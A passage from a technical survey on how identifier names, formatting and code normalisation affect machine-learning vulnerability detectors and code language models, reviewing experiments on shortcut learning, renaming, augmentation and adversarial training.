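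The experiment behind the 63.0% figure measures only the effect of the two structural patterns, not of names, since both versions of the data already had neutral names and no comments. It is still a good example of how to interpret a drop, because it includes a comparison. A second CodeBERT, trained on files without the patterns, scored 98.5% on files of that kind, so the cleaned files contain enough evidence to separate the classes, and CodeBERT can learn from it. That evidence may not be the flaw itself, because Germano and colleagues acknowledge that template-built code may contain clues they overlooked.

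### Names that belong to one project

No such convention marks the flaws in real code, so researchers have to infer the shortcuts from statistics. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models*, proposed a measure that is high for words that go with a label and occur in few projects. They call it conditional inverse document frequency, or Cond-Idf. For a word $w$, a label $l$ and a collection $\Pi$ of $N$ projects,

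$$\text{Cond-Idf}(w,l,\Pi)=p(l\mid w)\,\log\frac{N}{|\{\pi\in\Pi : w\in\pi\}|}.$$

The first factor is the share of the word's occurrences that fall in code with label $l$. The second factor is zero for a word that every project uses and grows as fewer projects use it. With 700 projects, a macro name that occurs in only one of them and has 90% of its occurrences in flawed functions scores $0.9\times\ln 700\approx 5.9$. If `malloc` occurs in 600 of the projects and 60% of its occurrences are in flawed functions, it scores $0.6\times\ln(700/600)\approx 0.09$.

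A word's rarity affects its Cond-Idf score far more than its link to the label does. If half of a word's occurrences are in flawed functions and the dataset is balanced, the word doesn't help predict the label. But if it occurs in only one of the 700 projects, it scores $0.5\times\ln 700\approx 3.3$, about 35 times as much as `malloc`. A high Cond-Idf is therefore good evidence that a word is specific to a project, but weaker evidence that it predicts the label.

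Li and colleagues collected 1,000 GitHub projects with flaws, balanced the two classes, and trained CodeBERT on 80% of the samples from 700 of the projects. To find out which words drove its predictions they used *integrated gradients*, a method that divides the credit for an output among the input tokens. It starts from a blank input $x'$, moves to the real input $x$ in $m$ small steps, and averages how strongly the output $f$ responds to each token on the way:

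$$\mathrm{IG}(x)=(x-x')\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x}.$$

Names that programmers chose for functions, variables and macros make up 51.8% of the vocabulary but 86.9% of the top 1% of tokens by credit. In 48.1% of the test samples, the three tokens with the most credit were all such names. One example allocates memory with `malloc` and never releases it, but almost all the credit went to the programmer's names instead of `malloc`. Li and colleagues also ranked the vocabulary by credit and fitted a curve to the words' Cond-Idf values, and the curve fell as the credit fell. From this match in general shape, they conclude that the model relies on words that are specific to a project and associated with a label in that project.

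Attribution scores show which tokens affect a model's output, but not how well the model would do without them. Accuracy on unseen projects comes closer to showing that. CodeBERT reached 81.7% on new samples from the projects it had trained on and 64.0% on 200 unseen projects, a drop of 17.7 points. An attack that searches for small, behaviour-preserving edits to mislead the model lowered accuracy on the unseen projects by only another 2.5 points, to 61.5%. Unseen projects differ in more than their names, so names can't explain the whole 17.7-point drop. But most names in an unseen project are already unfamiliar to the model, so further edits have few familiar names left to remove.

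### Training on FFmpeg and testing on QEMU

If names help only within the projects that a model has seen, renaming should lower its score on those projects but barely lower it, or even raise it, on others. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* tests this on Devign's two public projects, FFmpeg and QEMU. One split mixes functions from both projects at random, and the other uses FFmpeg for training and QEMU for testing. The normaliser replaces every identifier in the test code with the same placeholder.

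The classifier is a logistic regression, so its score before the final conversion to a probability is a weighted sum over tokens, and the sum splits into two parts:

$$z(x)=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{names}} w_j v_j(x)+\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{names}} w_j v_j(x),$$

where $v_j(x)$ measures how prominent token $j$ is in function $x$ and $w_j$ is its learned weight. Renaming removes the first sum, apart from whatever the placeholder itself contributes. The results below use PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, for which a random ranking scores about the share of flawed functions in the test set.

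| Input to the classifier | Random split, original | Random split, renamed | FFmpeg to QEMU, original | FFmpeg to QEMU, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 0.634 | 0.525 | 0.423 | 0.444 |
| Tokens, token pairs and code metrics | 0.642 | 0.549 | 0.436 | 0.458 |
| Code metrics only | 0.638 | 0.550 | 0.434 | 0.461 |
| Random ranking, approximately | 0.456 | 0.456 | 0.426 | 0.426 |

The sign flips because the weights $w_j$ reflect which names were associated with flaws in the training code. Under the random split, the test functions come from the same two projects, so those associations still hold. Even a name that only reveals the project is useful, since 51.0% of the FFmpeg functions are flawed, compared with 42.6% of the QEMU functions. When the classifier is trained on FFmpeg alone, names that occur only in FFmpeg contribute nothing to the scores of QEMU functions. Names common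 to both projects, such as `buf` or `ret`, have weights fitted to FFmpeg that may not suit QEMU. The first sum then acts as noise in the ranking, so removing it improves the ranking.

This explanation is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. The gain across projects starts from 0.423, which is no better than a random ranking of QEMU. The metrics-only classifier uses the number of non-blank lines, an approximate count of branches, the number of tokens, the depth of nested braces and the number of parameters. Renaming should leave all five unchanged, so it is more troubling that this classifier's score falls by 0.088 on the random split, almost as much as the token-only classifier's. The normaliser substitutes text without parsing it, so it probably changed more than the names. It can also overwrite words in comments, which the token classifiers read. An unknown part of each shift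 in the table therefore has nothing to do with identifiers.

### Language models under renaming

Language models are trained on far more code than a fine-tuned classifier and don't depend on the names in one dataset. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 rewrote the names in the code they included in prompts. None tested vulnerability detection, so their results apply to it only by analogy, and none tested a model released in 2026.

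Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, first asked four models to summarise code from two sources. ClassEval is a collection of Python classes with descriptive names, while LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contests, where variable names have a median length of about two characters. GPT-4o described one ClassEval program as a Minesweeper game when it saw the original names, but narrated updates to a grid line by line when they were removed. GPT-4o also judged the summaries, and its own score for class summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. DeepSeek V3, the least affected model, fell from 87.7 to 76.7. On the contest code, the average drop was about three points. A summary should state the code's purpose, and names are often the best evidence of that purpose, so a drop on this task doesn't show that a model relies on a shortcut.

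Predicting a program's output is a stricter test because the answer depends only on what the code does. Le, Pham and colleagues gave the models 37 complex ClassEval programs and 96 complex contest solutions, with the identifiers renamed in four ways. The table shows the share of correct first answers, averaged over GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Names in the code | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
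|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Placeholders such as `var1` | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Strings of near-identical characters | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading, such as `compute_max` for a sum | 81.1% | 87.2% |

Execution prediction also gets worse, by amounts that vary a good deal between models. On the contest code with placeholders, Llama 4 Maverick fell from 80.2% to 65.3%, while DeepSeek V3 fell only from 99.3% to 98.6%. Llama improved slightly with placeholders on ClassEval, but one program there accounts for 2.7 points, so small differences mean little.

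Memorisation may be one reason for the drop. Le, Pham and colleagues gave the programs new inputs that changed the correct output, then counted how often models still gave the output from the published benchmark. On the contest code with its original names, GPT-4o did so 13 times and Llama 4 Maverick 9 times. With misleading names, the counts fell to 2 and 3. For these two models, familiar names seem to trigger a remembered answer. Memorisation does not explain every drop, because DeepSeek V3 never repeated a published output on the new inputs for the contest code but still lost 7.5 points on that code when the names were strings of near-identical characters.

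The misleading names did less damage than placeholders on the contest code and about the same on ClassEval. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) found that misleading names did more damage than placeholders on tasks that involve identifying what code is for. Their framework, Face/Off, changes only local names, replacing them with either placeholders or names from an unrelated program. GPT-4o-mini's results depended heavily on the task.

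| Task for GPT-4o-mini | Original names | Placeholders | Another program's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a description fits the code | 88.3% | 79.7% | 67.9% |
| Choose between the code's own description and the other program's | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |
| Complete a partly written function | 88.2% | 83.9% | 73.2% |
| Name the type of a variable | 82.6% | 79.5% | 84.9% |

On the first three tasks, every model did worse with names taken from another program than with placeholders. On code completion, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 improved from 86.2% to 89.4% with placeholders but fell to 57.5% with another program's names. In one case, GPT-3.5-turbo had to finish a function that computes a mean absolute deviation. With names such as `even_odd_count`, it wrote code to count odd and even numbers, although the existing lines calculated an average.

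The last row is a control, which shows that names matter less when nearby code reveals the type. Shen and colleagues selected 317 Python variables whose type follows from nearby code, for instance because the program assigns a list to them, and renamed only that variable in each case. Across three models, accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

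Misleading names can also confuse people, though perhaps not the most experienced programmers. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven small open models with 50 computer science students, whose results came from an earlier study. The models and students predicted the output of the same 20 short Python and JavaScript functions.

| | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
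|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Least experienced students | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

The two models in the table are the strongest of the seven. Meaningless names made almost no difference to them, while misleading names lowered their scores by 11 to 12 points. The other five models answered only 5% to 16% of the questions correctly on the original code, so their scores had little room to fall. Most of the larger model's loss came from JavaScript, where its score fell from 58% to 38%, compared with a fall from 70% to 65% in Python. The improvement among experienced students is striking, but it comes from a subgroup of 50 participants and 20 functions. The model results conflict with those for the larger models in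 *When Names Disappear*, which handled misleading names comparatively well when predicting outputs. How much misleading names hurt performance evidently depends on the model as well as the task.

More capable models may lose very little accuracy. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, asked seven models to translate programs into Python and tested the translations. They altered the source programs in five ways, which included renaming, inserting code that never runs, and stripping comments and whitespace. GPT-4.1 translated 92.9% of the original programs correctly and an average of 90.0% across the five alterations. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 88.3% to 90.5%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell from 71.8% to 59.6%. Wen and colleagues report the five methods separately only for Java, where the seven models averaged 54.1% on the original code,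 58.2% after renaming and 56.6% after the removal of comments and whitespace.

This is the best evidence in the group that a model can do without surface cues, but a model that recognises the programming problem can write the Python solution without following the altered code closely. The programs come from HumanEval, a widely used benchmark from 2021, and the input could include the problem's prompt.

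### A lost cue or an unfamiliar input

Models that work quite differently can all drop ten points after renaming, so the size of $\Delta$ doesn't distinguish between them. One model may have relied on a shortcut, such as a naming habit of one project. Another may have used names that accurately describe the code, as `len` does in `save_name`. A third may follow the logic of ordinary code well but do worse on text unlike its training data. If the training functions contain no placeholders, training doesn't determine how the model will treat a function full of `VAR1` and `FUN2`.

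*When Names Disappear* shows that unfamiliar names may lower a model's score for reasons other than lost meaning. Replacing names with strings of near-identical characters lowered scores on the contest code by about 14 points, twice as much as using placeholders. Yet these strings remove no more meaning than `var1` does, and they don't mislead anyone about a variable's purpose. The most likely reason for the larger drop is that the strings are hard to tell apart, which makes it difficult to follow a value through the program. A researcher who had tried only these strings would have overestimated how much the models depend on meaningful names.

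Unfamiliar input can also change how likely a model is to give a certain answer without changing what it can work out. When Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether a description fitted a piece of code, replacing the original names with placeholders lowered the share of correct descriptions it accepted from 76.5% to 59.5%. It rejected every wrong description in both conditions. But when it had to choose between the correct description and a wrong one, it was right 99.0% of the time in both conditions. The placeholders had made the model less likely to answer yes, but it could still tell which description belonged to the code, at least when the alternative was as different as these were.

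A flaw detector can fail in the same way. Suppose it gives flawed functions a score of 0.7 and sound ones 0.4, and raises an alarm above 0.5. If renaming lowers every score by 0.25, the detector misses every flaw and its F1 falls from 100% to zero. Its AUC stays at 100% because every flawed function still scores higher than every sound one. In the FFmpeg and QEMU experiment, F1 at a fixed threshold could also change sharply after renaming, while ranking quality changed more smoothly. A reported fall in F1 alone may therefore be due to a poorly placed threshold.

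Misleading names give better evidence of dependence, because we can predict which mistake a model will make if it relies on them. In Face/Off's two-way choice, a wrong answer means that the model picked the description of the program the names came from. GPT-4o-mini did so in 1% of cases with placeholders and 24% with the other program's names. LLaMA3-70B went from 1% to 27%. Strangeness alone would not push answers towards that particular description, and ordinary names are less strange than placeholders. These models therefore give names too much weight when the names and the code conflict. The result doesn't show that using names is a mistake when they agree with the code, and methods such as CREAM and CausalVul try to keep the helpful influence of names while reducing the misleading one.

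The absence of a drop is no easier to interpret, since the 40-line rule from the previous section also has $\Delta=0$ under renaming.

Unfamiliarity with placeholders is the easiest of these explanations to check. A researcher can train a second model on normalised code, as Germano and colleagues did with their cleaned files, and test both models on the same rewritten functions. Suppose the first model scores 80% on ordinary test code and 60% on renamed code, and the second scores 75% on the renamed code. Then training on renamed code recovers 15 of the 20 lost points, and the test-time experiment overstated the dependence on names by a factor of four. The remaining 5 points are an estimate of how much the names themselves contributed to accuracy on that dataset, whether as shortcuts or as legitimate evidence.

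## Training on normalised code

A detector trained on normalised functions has already been exposed to placeholders and a uniform layout before the test, so its score on normalised test code shows how well it can do without the deleted cues. Normalising the test code alone could only suggest this. The score doesn't show whether the detector transfers to other projects.

### Uniform formatting on BigVul

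Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Promises*, ran this experiment on code layout. They fine-tuned two language models, LineVul and CodeT5+, each with 220 to 250 million parameters, on BigVul. Their copy holds 26,635 vulnerable and 352,606 non-vulnerable functions, about twice the count given earlier. They trained each model separately on three versions of the functions: the originals, a version that a formatter had put into one style, and a version that a lexer had split into tokens separated by single spaces, with no line breaks.

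They then rewrote the test functions with three classes of transformation:

- Styling runs clang-format with one of four published styles (Chromium, Google, LLVM and Mozilla).
- Uglification deletes comments, replaces every variable name with twelve random letters and formats the result. A variant also removes all unnecessary whitespace.
- Obfuscation renames variables and functions at random, deletes comments, inserts superfluous statements and function definitions, and writes numbers in a different base.

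One function from the PHP interpreter shows what LineVul had learned from the original code. The function is flawed because it converts a value from a hash table to a floating-point number without checking its type. LineVul flagged the function, but it gave the most attention to an unrelated line that creates a 3-by-3 matrix of zeros. The tokens `float`, `{{` and `}}` occur together 198 times in flawed training functions and 67 times in sound ones. Because sound functions outnumber flawed ones thirteen to one, the combination is roughly 40 times as frequent among flawed functions. When the researchers wrote the matrix size `3` as `3 & 0xF` and made a few similar edits, LineVul classified the function as clean.

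The table gives balanced accuracy, for which random guessing scores 50%.

| Test code | LineVul, original training code | LineVul, formatted | LineVul, tokens | CodeT5+, original training code | CodeT5+, formatted | CodeT5+, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 93.1% | 83.6% | 65.2% | 94.6% | 83.2% | 59.5% |
| Four styles | 57.7–59.0% | 67.6–68.7% | 65.3% | 59.0–59.2% | 66.2–66.5% | 59.6% |
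| Uglified | 50.4% | 55.8% | 60.3% | 50.7% | 55.6% | 55.3% |
| Obfuscated | 52.1% | 57.3% | 60.7% | 53.6% | 59.4% | 60.7% |

Reformatting the test code lowers the scores of models trained on original code by about 35 points. Formatters don't add or remove flaws, so most of the models' apparent skill depended on layout. Imgrund and colleagues attribute this to project habits, since many projects format their code automatically and style can therefore identify a project much as names do. Unfamiliar input is a weaker explanation here than it is for placeholders, because real projects use all four styles.

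Training on formatted code recovers about 7 to 10 of those points, and the models reach 66% to 69% on formatted test code. They fall back to about 56% when the test code also has random names and no comments. This result is weak evidence about normalising names because no model trained on renamed code. The researchers left names in the training code to measure how much the models relied on them.

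The row labelled "None" is hard to interpret for the models trained on formatted code. The label suggests that the test functions kept their original layout. But then LineVul, trained only on formatted functions, did 15 points better on unformatted ones, the opposite of what one would expect. The results would make more sense if the functions in this row were in the training style and that style were not among the four tested. The paper doesn't name the training style. On the first reading, LineVul trained on formatted code scores about 68% on formatted functions. On the second, it scores about 84% on functions formatted in the training style, and the 68% reflects a mismatch between styles.

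Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, fine-tuned detectors under one whitespace rule and tested them under three. The detectors did best when the training and test rules matched. Formatting the training data but not the code scanned later can therefore reduce accuracy.

When trained on tokens, LineVul scored 65.21% on the original test functions and 65.25% in each of the four styles, as expected if the lexer also discards the layout of the test code. Training on tokens lowers scores on ordinary functions, an effect Imgrund and colleagues attribute to the difference between a bare list of tokens and the code on which the models were pre-trained. Three other networks in the study, two of which read graphs instead of text, scored between 60% and 64% on both original and reformatted functions.

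### Causal accuracy

Imgrund and colleagues also condense the results for each model into one number. They treat the reason for the label as a cause $C$ and incidental features such as style as artefacts $A$. In the original data, $A$ varies with the label. If one averages a model's predictions over many versions of the same function, each with different artefacts, the style that the function happened to come in no longer decides the answer. In the notation of causal inference,

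$$P(Y\mid do(C))\approx\sum_{a\in A'}P(Y\mid C,A=a)\,P(a),\qquad P(a)=\frac{P_\theta(a)}{\sum_{a'\in A'}P_\theta(a')}.$$

Here $Y$ is the predicted label, $A'$ is the set of transformations, and $P_\theta(a)$ is the likelihood that a generative language model assigns to the code after transformation $a$, so versions that look like natural code get more weight. Causal accuracy is the balanced accuracy of these averaged predictions. Averaging works like a vote, so causal accuracy can exceed the score on any single version. For example, one of the other networks has a causal accuracy of 64.8% but scores at most 62.8% on any single transformation.

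The *confounding effect* $c$ compares this result with the ordinary score:

$$c=\frac{\text{causal accuracy}-\text{ordinary accuracy}}{\text{ordinary accuracy}}.$$

LineVul has a causal accuracy of 58.7% when trained on original code, 67.5% when trained on formatted code and 65.0% when trained on tokens. Relative to the first row of the table, $c$ is about −37%, −19% and 0%, respectively.

A value near zero means that the transformations in $A'$ barely affect the model, which is a narrower claim than the word "causal" suggests. Running a formatter hardly changes a function's length in tokens, so a detector that flags long functions would have a high causal accuracy and a $c$ close to zero. The weighting also favours layout, because four of the nine transformations change only style, and those that introduce random twelve-letter names get less weight because the resulting code looks unnatural.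 As a result, LineVul's 67.5% is close to its scores on formatted code and far above its 55.8% on uglified code.

Formatting the training code did not help LineVul find flawed lines either. Its top-ranked line was flawed in 40.3% of the flawed functions after training on original code and in 39.8% after training on formatted code. A random ordering would give 26.9%. The rankings come from attention scores in the model's first layer, which are an indirect measure of what determines its answer.

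The most useful result for transfer comes from a short test at the end of the paper, in which Imgrund and colleagues applied LineVul to flaws from Chromium and Debian that were not in its training set. The original version scored 50% balanced accuracy, the token version 55% and the version trained on formatted code 64%. The original model had looked almost perfect on BigVul but was no better than chance on this test, and a simple change to its training data made it somewhat useful. The test covers only one model and one dataset, and although its functions don't overlap with the training set, they may come from projects that are in BigVul. Still, the 14-point gain fits the weak hypothesis, since removing a shortcut improved performance on code from another source.

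### When the training edit differs from the test edit

Formatting code removes one kind of surface cue. A model that has learned what flawed code does should classify code the same way after any edit that preserves its behaviour, including kinds of edits absent from the training data. Risse and Böhme (2023) designed an experiment to test this in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*.

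The study used ten specific edits and an eleventh that applies one of the ten at random to each function. Three of the ten rename the function, rename its parameters or reorder its parameters. Another three insert comments, delete comments or add whitespace. The other four insert code that never runs, move the function's body into a separate function, add an empty function and a call to it, or paste code from the training set into the function as a comment.

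Let $S(Tr,Te)$ be the score of a model trained on $Tr$ and tested on $Te$, and let a subscript $k$ mark data after edit $k$. The experiment measures three changes, averaged over the edits:

$$S(Tr,Te_k)-S(Tr,Te),\qquad S(Tr_k,Te_k)-S(Tr,Te),\qquad S(Tr_k,Te_j)-S(Tr,Te)\ \text{ for } j\neq k.$$

The researchers measured the effects of editing only the test code, making the same edit in training and test code, and training with one edit and testing with another. They did this for six fine-tuned language models, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, on the public Devign data and the dataset that came with VulDeePecker. They first removed duplicates from the VulDeePecker data and replaced comments and other tokens that revealed the label.

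| | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training and test code | 65.7% | 87.2% |
| Edit in test code only | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Same edit in training and test code | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| Different edits in training and test code | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

Averaged over the six models, training with the matching edit restores 69.0% of the lost score on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Training with a different edit increases the loss by 30.2% on Devign and 77.5% on VulDeePecker, relative to the loss when only the test code changes. Models with small initial losses account for much of the 77.5%. For example, CoTexT's F1 on VulDeePecker fell by 0.6 points when only the test code changed and by 2.0 points with mismatched training. GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa, which lost the most on VulDeePecker, did slightly better with mismatched training than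 when only the test code changed.

The pattern nonetheless supports Risse and Böhme's conclusion that models adapt to the particular edit. For example, when a model is trained on functions with training code pasted into a comment, the comments have no relation to the label, so the model can lower its penalty by giving them less weight. This makes it more robust to pasted comments but teaches it nothing about the order of parameters. If training had instead pushed the model towards the reason for the label, robustness to one edit should have brought at least some robustness to the others.

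Variety in the training edits helped a little. In a further run, the researchers gave each training function a random edit from nine of the ten edits and tested on the tenth. This recovered more of the loss than training on a single different edit did, but less than training on the matching edit. Several of the ten edits add comments, so the held-out edit often resembled one used in training.

The individual edits also show how much a normaliser could contribute. On Devign, renaming parameters or functions, deleting comments and adding whitespace each cost the models about one point or less. Three edits did more damage:

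| Edit to the test code | Loss of accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|
| Reorder the parameters | 2.3–10.6 points |
| Add an empty function and a call to it | 1.8–18.1 points |
| Paste training code in as a comment | 2.1–11.5 points |

A normaliser that deletes comments would cancel the last of these. Risse and Böhme acknowledge that mapping names to standard ones would cancel some of their other edits too, but parameter order and extra calls would remain. The losses are also far smaller than the 35 points LineVul lost on BigVul when the code was reformatted. Inserting whitespace is a milder edit than a complete reformat, and models that score 66% on Devign can fall less far than a model that scores 93%. The benefit of normalised training thus depends on how strongly the surface cues in a dataset predict the label.

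### Exact invariance and learned invariance

Only some of these matched conditions are normalisation. Deleting every comment from both training and test code is normalisation, because comments can then no longer affect the classifier. Renaming parameters to random tokens in both is *data augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of the data. The classifier still receives names, though uninformative ones, and has to learn to disregard them.

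Normalising at both ends gives the exact invariance described earlier, for the edits that the normaliser undoes. Augmentation changes the training objective instead. With $\ell$ for the penalty on one example and $t$ for a random edit from the set $T$, the model minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\ell\big(c(t(x_i)),\,y_i\big)\big].$$

Augmentation rewards a model for giving the right answer on average over the renamed versions it happens to receive. It doesn't require the same answer for all of them, and it sets no condition on functions outside the training set. Training also can't cover every version, since a function with five names and a vocabulary of 10,000 possible replacements has about $10^{20}$ renamings. In `save_name`, a normaliser turns the variable `len` into `VAR2` whatever the programmer called it, whereas an augmented model might receive `len`,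 `table` and `kq` during training and still respond differently to `safe_len`.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured the gap between the average and the worst case. They trained two networks to predict a Java method's name from its body, then attacked them with the eight edits described earlier. Their attack tries each edit and uses the network's gradients to choose the inserted name or string that will raise the penalty most. Renaming one local variable at random lowered the F1 of seq2seq, the network that reads tokens, by 0.3 points, compared with 2.2 points when the attack chose the new name.

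They compared ordinary training with augmentation, which adds one randomly edited copy of each method, and with *adversarial training*, which uses the attack itself to produce the training examples:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{q}\ \ell\big(c_w(q(x)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $w$ are the network's parameters and $q$ ranges over the edits available to the attacker. The second network, code2seq, reads paths through the syntax tree.

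| Training | seq2seq, ordinary test code | seq2seq, under attack | code2seq, ordinary test code | code2seq, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.8 | 23.3 | 41.4 | 24.6 |
| Augmentation | 38.8 | 27.8 | 42.3 | 23.4 |
| Adversarial | 40.7 | 32.0 | 43.6 | 31.6 |

Augmentation recovered about a third of the loss for one network and none for the other. Adversarial training did better but still left drops of 9 and 12 points. Renaming before both training and prediction would cancel the three renaming edits. It would not cancel the error-handler edit, which hurt seq2seq most and lowered its score by 9.4 points. Learned invariance is weaker than normalisation but can cover edits that no practical normaliser undoes.

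Augmentation also leaves the original names available to the model. For example, *VulnScout-C* (2026), which presents a small detector for C code, renames identifiers at random with a probability of 0.2 during training and swaps equivalent expressions such as `i++` and `i = i + 1`. Most training functions keep their original names, so a model can lower its training loss by using names where they look natural and relying on other features where they do not.

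A comparison from outside vulnerability detection suggests that models do something like this. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, the study behind the Face/Off framework, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models to summarise code, using original code, code with names replaced by placeholders, or an equal mixture of the two. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording the model reproduces in the same order.

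| Model and training code | Original names in test | Placeholders in test | Misleading names in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, original | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| CodeT5, placeholders | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| CodeT5, mixture | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, original | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, placeholders | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, mixture | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 |

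When trained on the mixture, CodeT5 keeps its full score on original names and matches the placeholder-trained model on placeholders. But it is hardly better than the ordinary model on misleading names (12.34 against 11.69), which suggests that it still relies on names that look natural. Training on placeholders alone gives more protection but lowers the score on original code by 1.8 points. If the researchers had also replaced the names in the test code, the original and misleading names would have become the same placeholders, and the model would have scored 19.24 on both.

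These figures allow the retraining check described at the end of the previous section. CodeT5 loses 5.89 points when only the test code has placeholders, and retraining recovers 2.49 of them, or 42%. Retraining recovers 49% of the drop for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and 36% for CodeBERT. For these models, a third to a half of the test-time drop came from unfamiliar input or from learned behaviour that training could change. The rest reflects the value of the names themselves. In summarisation, most of that value is legitimate, because the reference summaries describe the code's purpose, which good names also express.

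### Detectors trained without names or literals

Ablation studies in vulnerability detection, which compare detectors trained with and without one component of the pipeline, mostly report gains from removing names. In *Variables are a Curse in Software Vulnerability Prediction*, Groppe, Groppe and Möller (2024) removed variable names, literal values and array sizes from the syntax trees used to train a network. They linked each use of a variable to its declaration, which, like numbered placeholders, shows which uses refer to the same variable. They kept the names of called functions. In each case, the training and test data came from the same collection.

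| F1 | Chromium and Debian | FFmpeg and QEMU | VDISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code text, with names and literals | 30.2% | 57.0% | 75.6% |
| Names and literal values removed | 45.0% | 62.3% | 79.9% |
| Flagging every function | 13.2% | 60.8% | 63.4% |

The last row follows from the share of flawed functions in each collection. On FFmpeg and QEMU it accounts for most of the better detector's result, although accuracy there also rose, from 55.4% to 60.4%. The gain on Chromium and Debian is large, but Groppe and colleagues changed how each node of the tree is represented as well as normalising the names. Their baseline represents a node by the average of all the tokens in its piece of code, while their own network uses the node's class, name and data type. The paper defines a version of this second scheme that keeps variable names, which would have isolated the effect of the names, but reports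 no results for it. Groppe and colleagues also report the best scores from ten random starting points, and they used the same 20% of the data for validation and evaluation.

A cleaner comparison comes from a related task. Static analysers produce many false warnings, and the tool DeFP ranks the warnings so that programmers can check the likely flaws first. *Ranking Warnings of Static Analysis Tools Using Representation Learning* (2021) reports DeFP's results with and without replacing identifiers with general symbols. Among the top 20% of warnings, DeFP found 105 real buffer overflows with the replacement and 96 without it, which is a useful gain. For null-pointer errors, where a program follows an address that points nowhere, the counts were nearly equal, at 12 and 11. The replacement also cut the vocabulary for buffer overflows from 37,170 tokens to 512, so the gain may come as much from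 fewer rare words as from fewer shortcuts, since a network can learn more from a placeholder it sees thousands of times than from a name it hardly ever sees.

Developers who normalise code rarely normalise all of it. *RealVul* (2024), a system for finding flaws in PHP web applications, renames variables to `var0`, `var1` and so on, and uses keywords to cut long strings such as blocks of HTML. Its developers report that cutting the strings helped. The system keeps the programmers' function names because they indicate what a function does. This assumes that function names carry more evidence than bias, which may well be true for a detector of a single kind of web flaw.

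A high score after training on normalised code can also have nothing to do with the normalisation. In *Evaluating LLaMA 3.2 for Software Vulnerability Detection*, Gonçalves, Silva and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model with 1.23 billion parameters on DiverseVul after removing comments and replacing strings, variable names and function names. They report an F1 of 66%, against a baseline of 47%. The baseline appears to be the 47.2% that Chen and colleagues obtained with a different model on data where flaws are rare. Gonçalves and colleagues used a random split of 5,000 flawed and 5,000 sound functions, and flagging every function in such balanced data gives an F1 of 67%.

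Gonçalves and colleagues' data preparation is more informative than their score. The normaliser processed 268,253 functions and reported errors on another 62,239, nearly a fifth of the total, because of macros. It also exposed 7,901 duplicates. Some pairs differed only in the function's name and had opposite labels, so a model trained on the original text could fit both labels only by memorising the names. Such duplicates matter for any ablation with a random split, because normalisation makes the two copies identical, and a model that has memorised one in training will recognise the other in the test. Gonçalves and colleagues removed the duplicates before splitting. Otherwise, normalised training could raise the test score by making leaked functions easier to recognise.

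Random splits within one collection cannot show whether training without names helps on unseen projects. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* trains a logistic regression on FFmpeg and tests it on QEMU, but it renames only the test code, so the model learned its weights for all the other tokens while names were available. Retraining the same model on renamed FFmpeg functions would let those weights change. They might shift towards operations such as `memcpy`, or towards anything else that separates the classes in FFmpeg, including length. Only the first shift is likely to help on QEMU.

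## Function size and syntactic shape remain after normalisation

Running a formatter removes some cues completely. In BigVul, Bian and colleagues found trailing spaces in 59% of the functions that fixing commits had changed and in 2.3% of the untouched ones, and reformatting deletes all of these spaces. But a long function with many variables is still long and still has many variables after normalisation, because renaming a variable leaves its declaration in place and deleting a comment leaves the branch below it.

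### What a model can still count

A *code metric* is a number that a tool computes from the syntax of code. The table gives seven code metrics for the longer version of `save_name`, the same function after the full pipeline, and the repaired function, which has `32` in the check.

| Metric | Original | Fully normalised | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, without comments | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Parameters | 2 | 2 | 2 |
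| Declarations of local variables | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `if` statements without `else` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `return` statements | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Calls whose result the function ignores | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Numbers other than −1, 0 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only the last row changes under normalisation, and a model can still count the `NUM` tokens. Weissberg and colleagues define their metrics in a way that shows why the other rows stay the same. For a syntax tree $t$, a metric is

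$$\mu(t)=R\big(M(F(t))\big).$$

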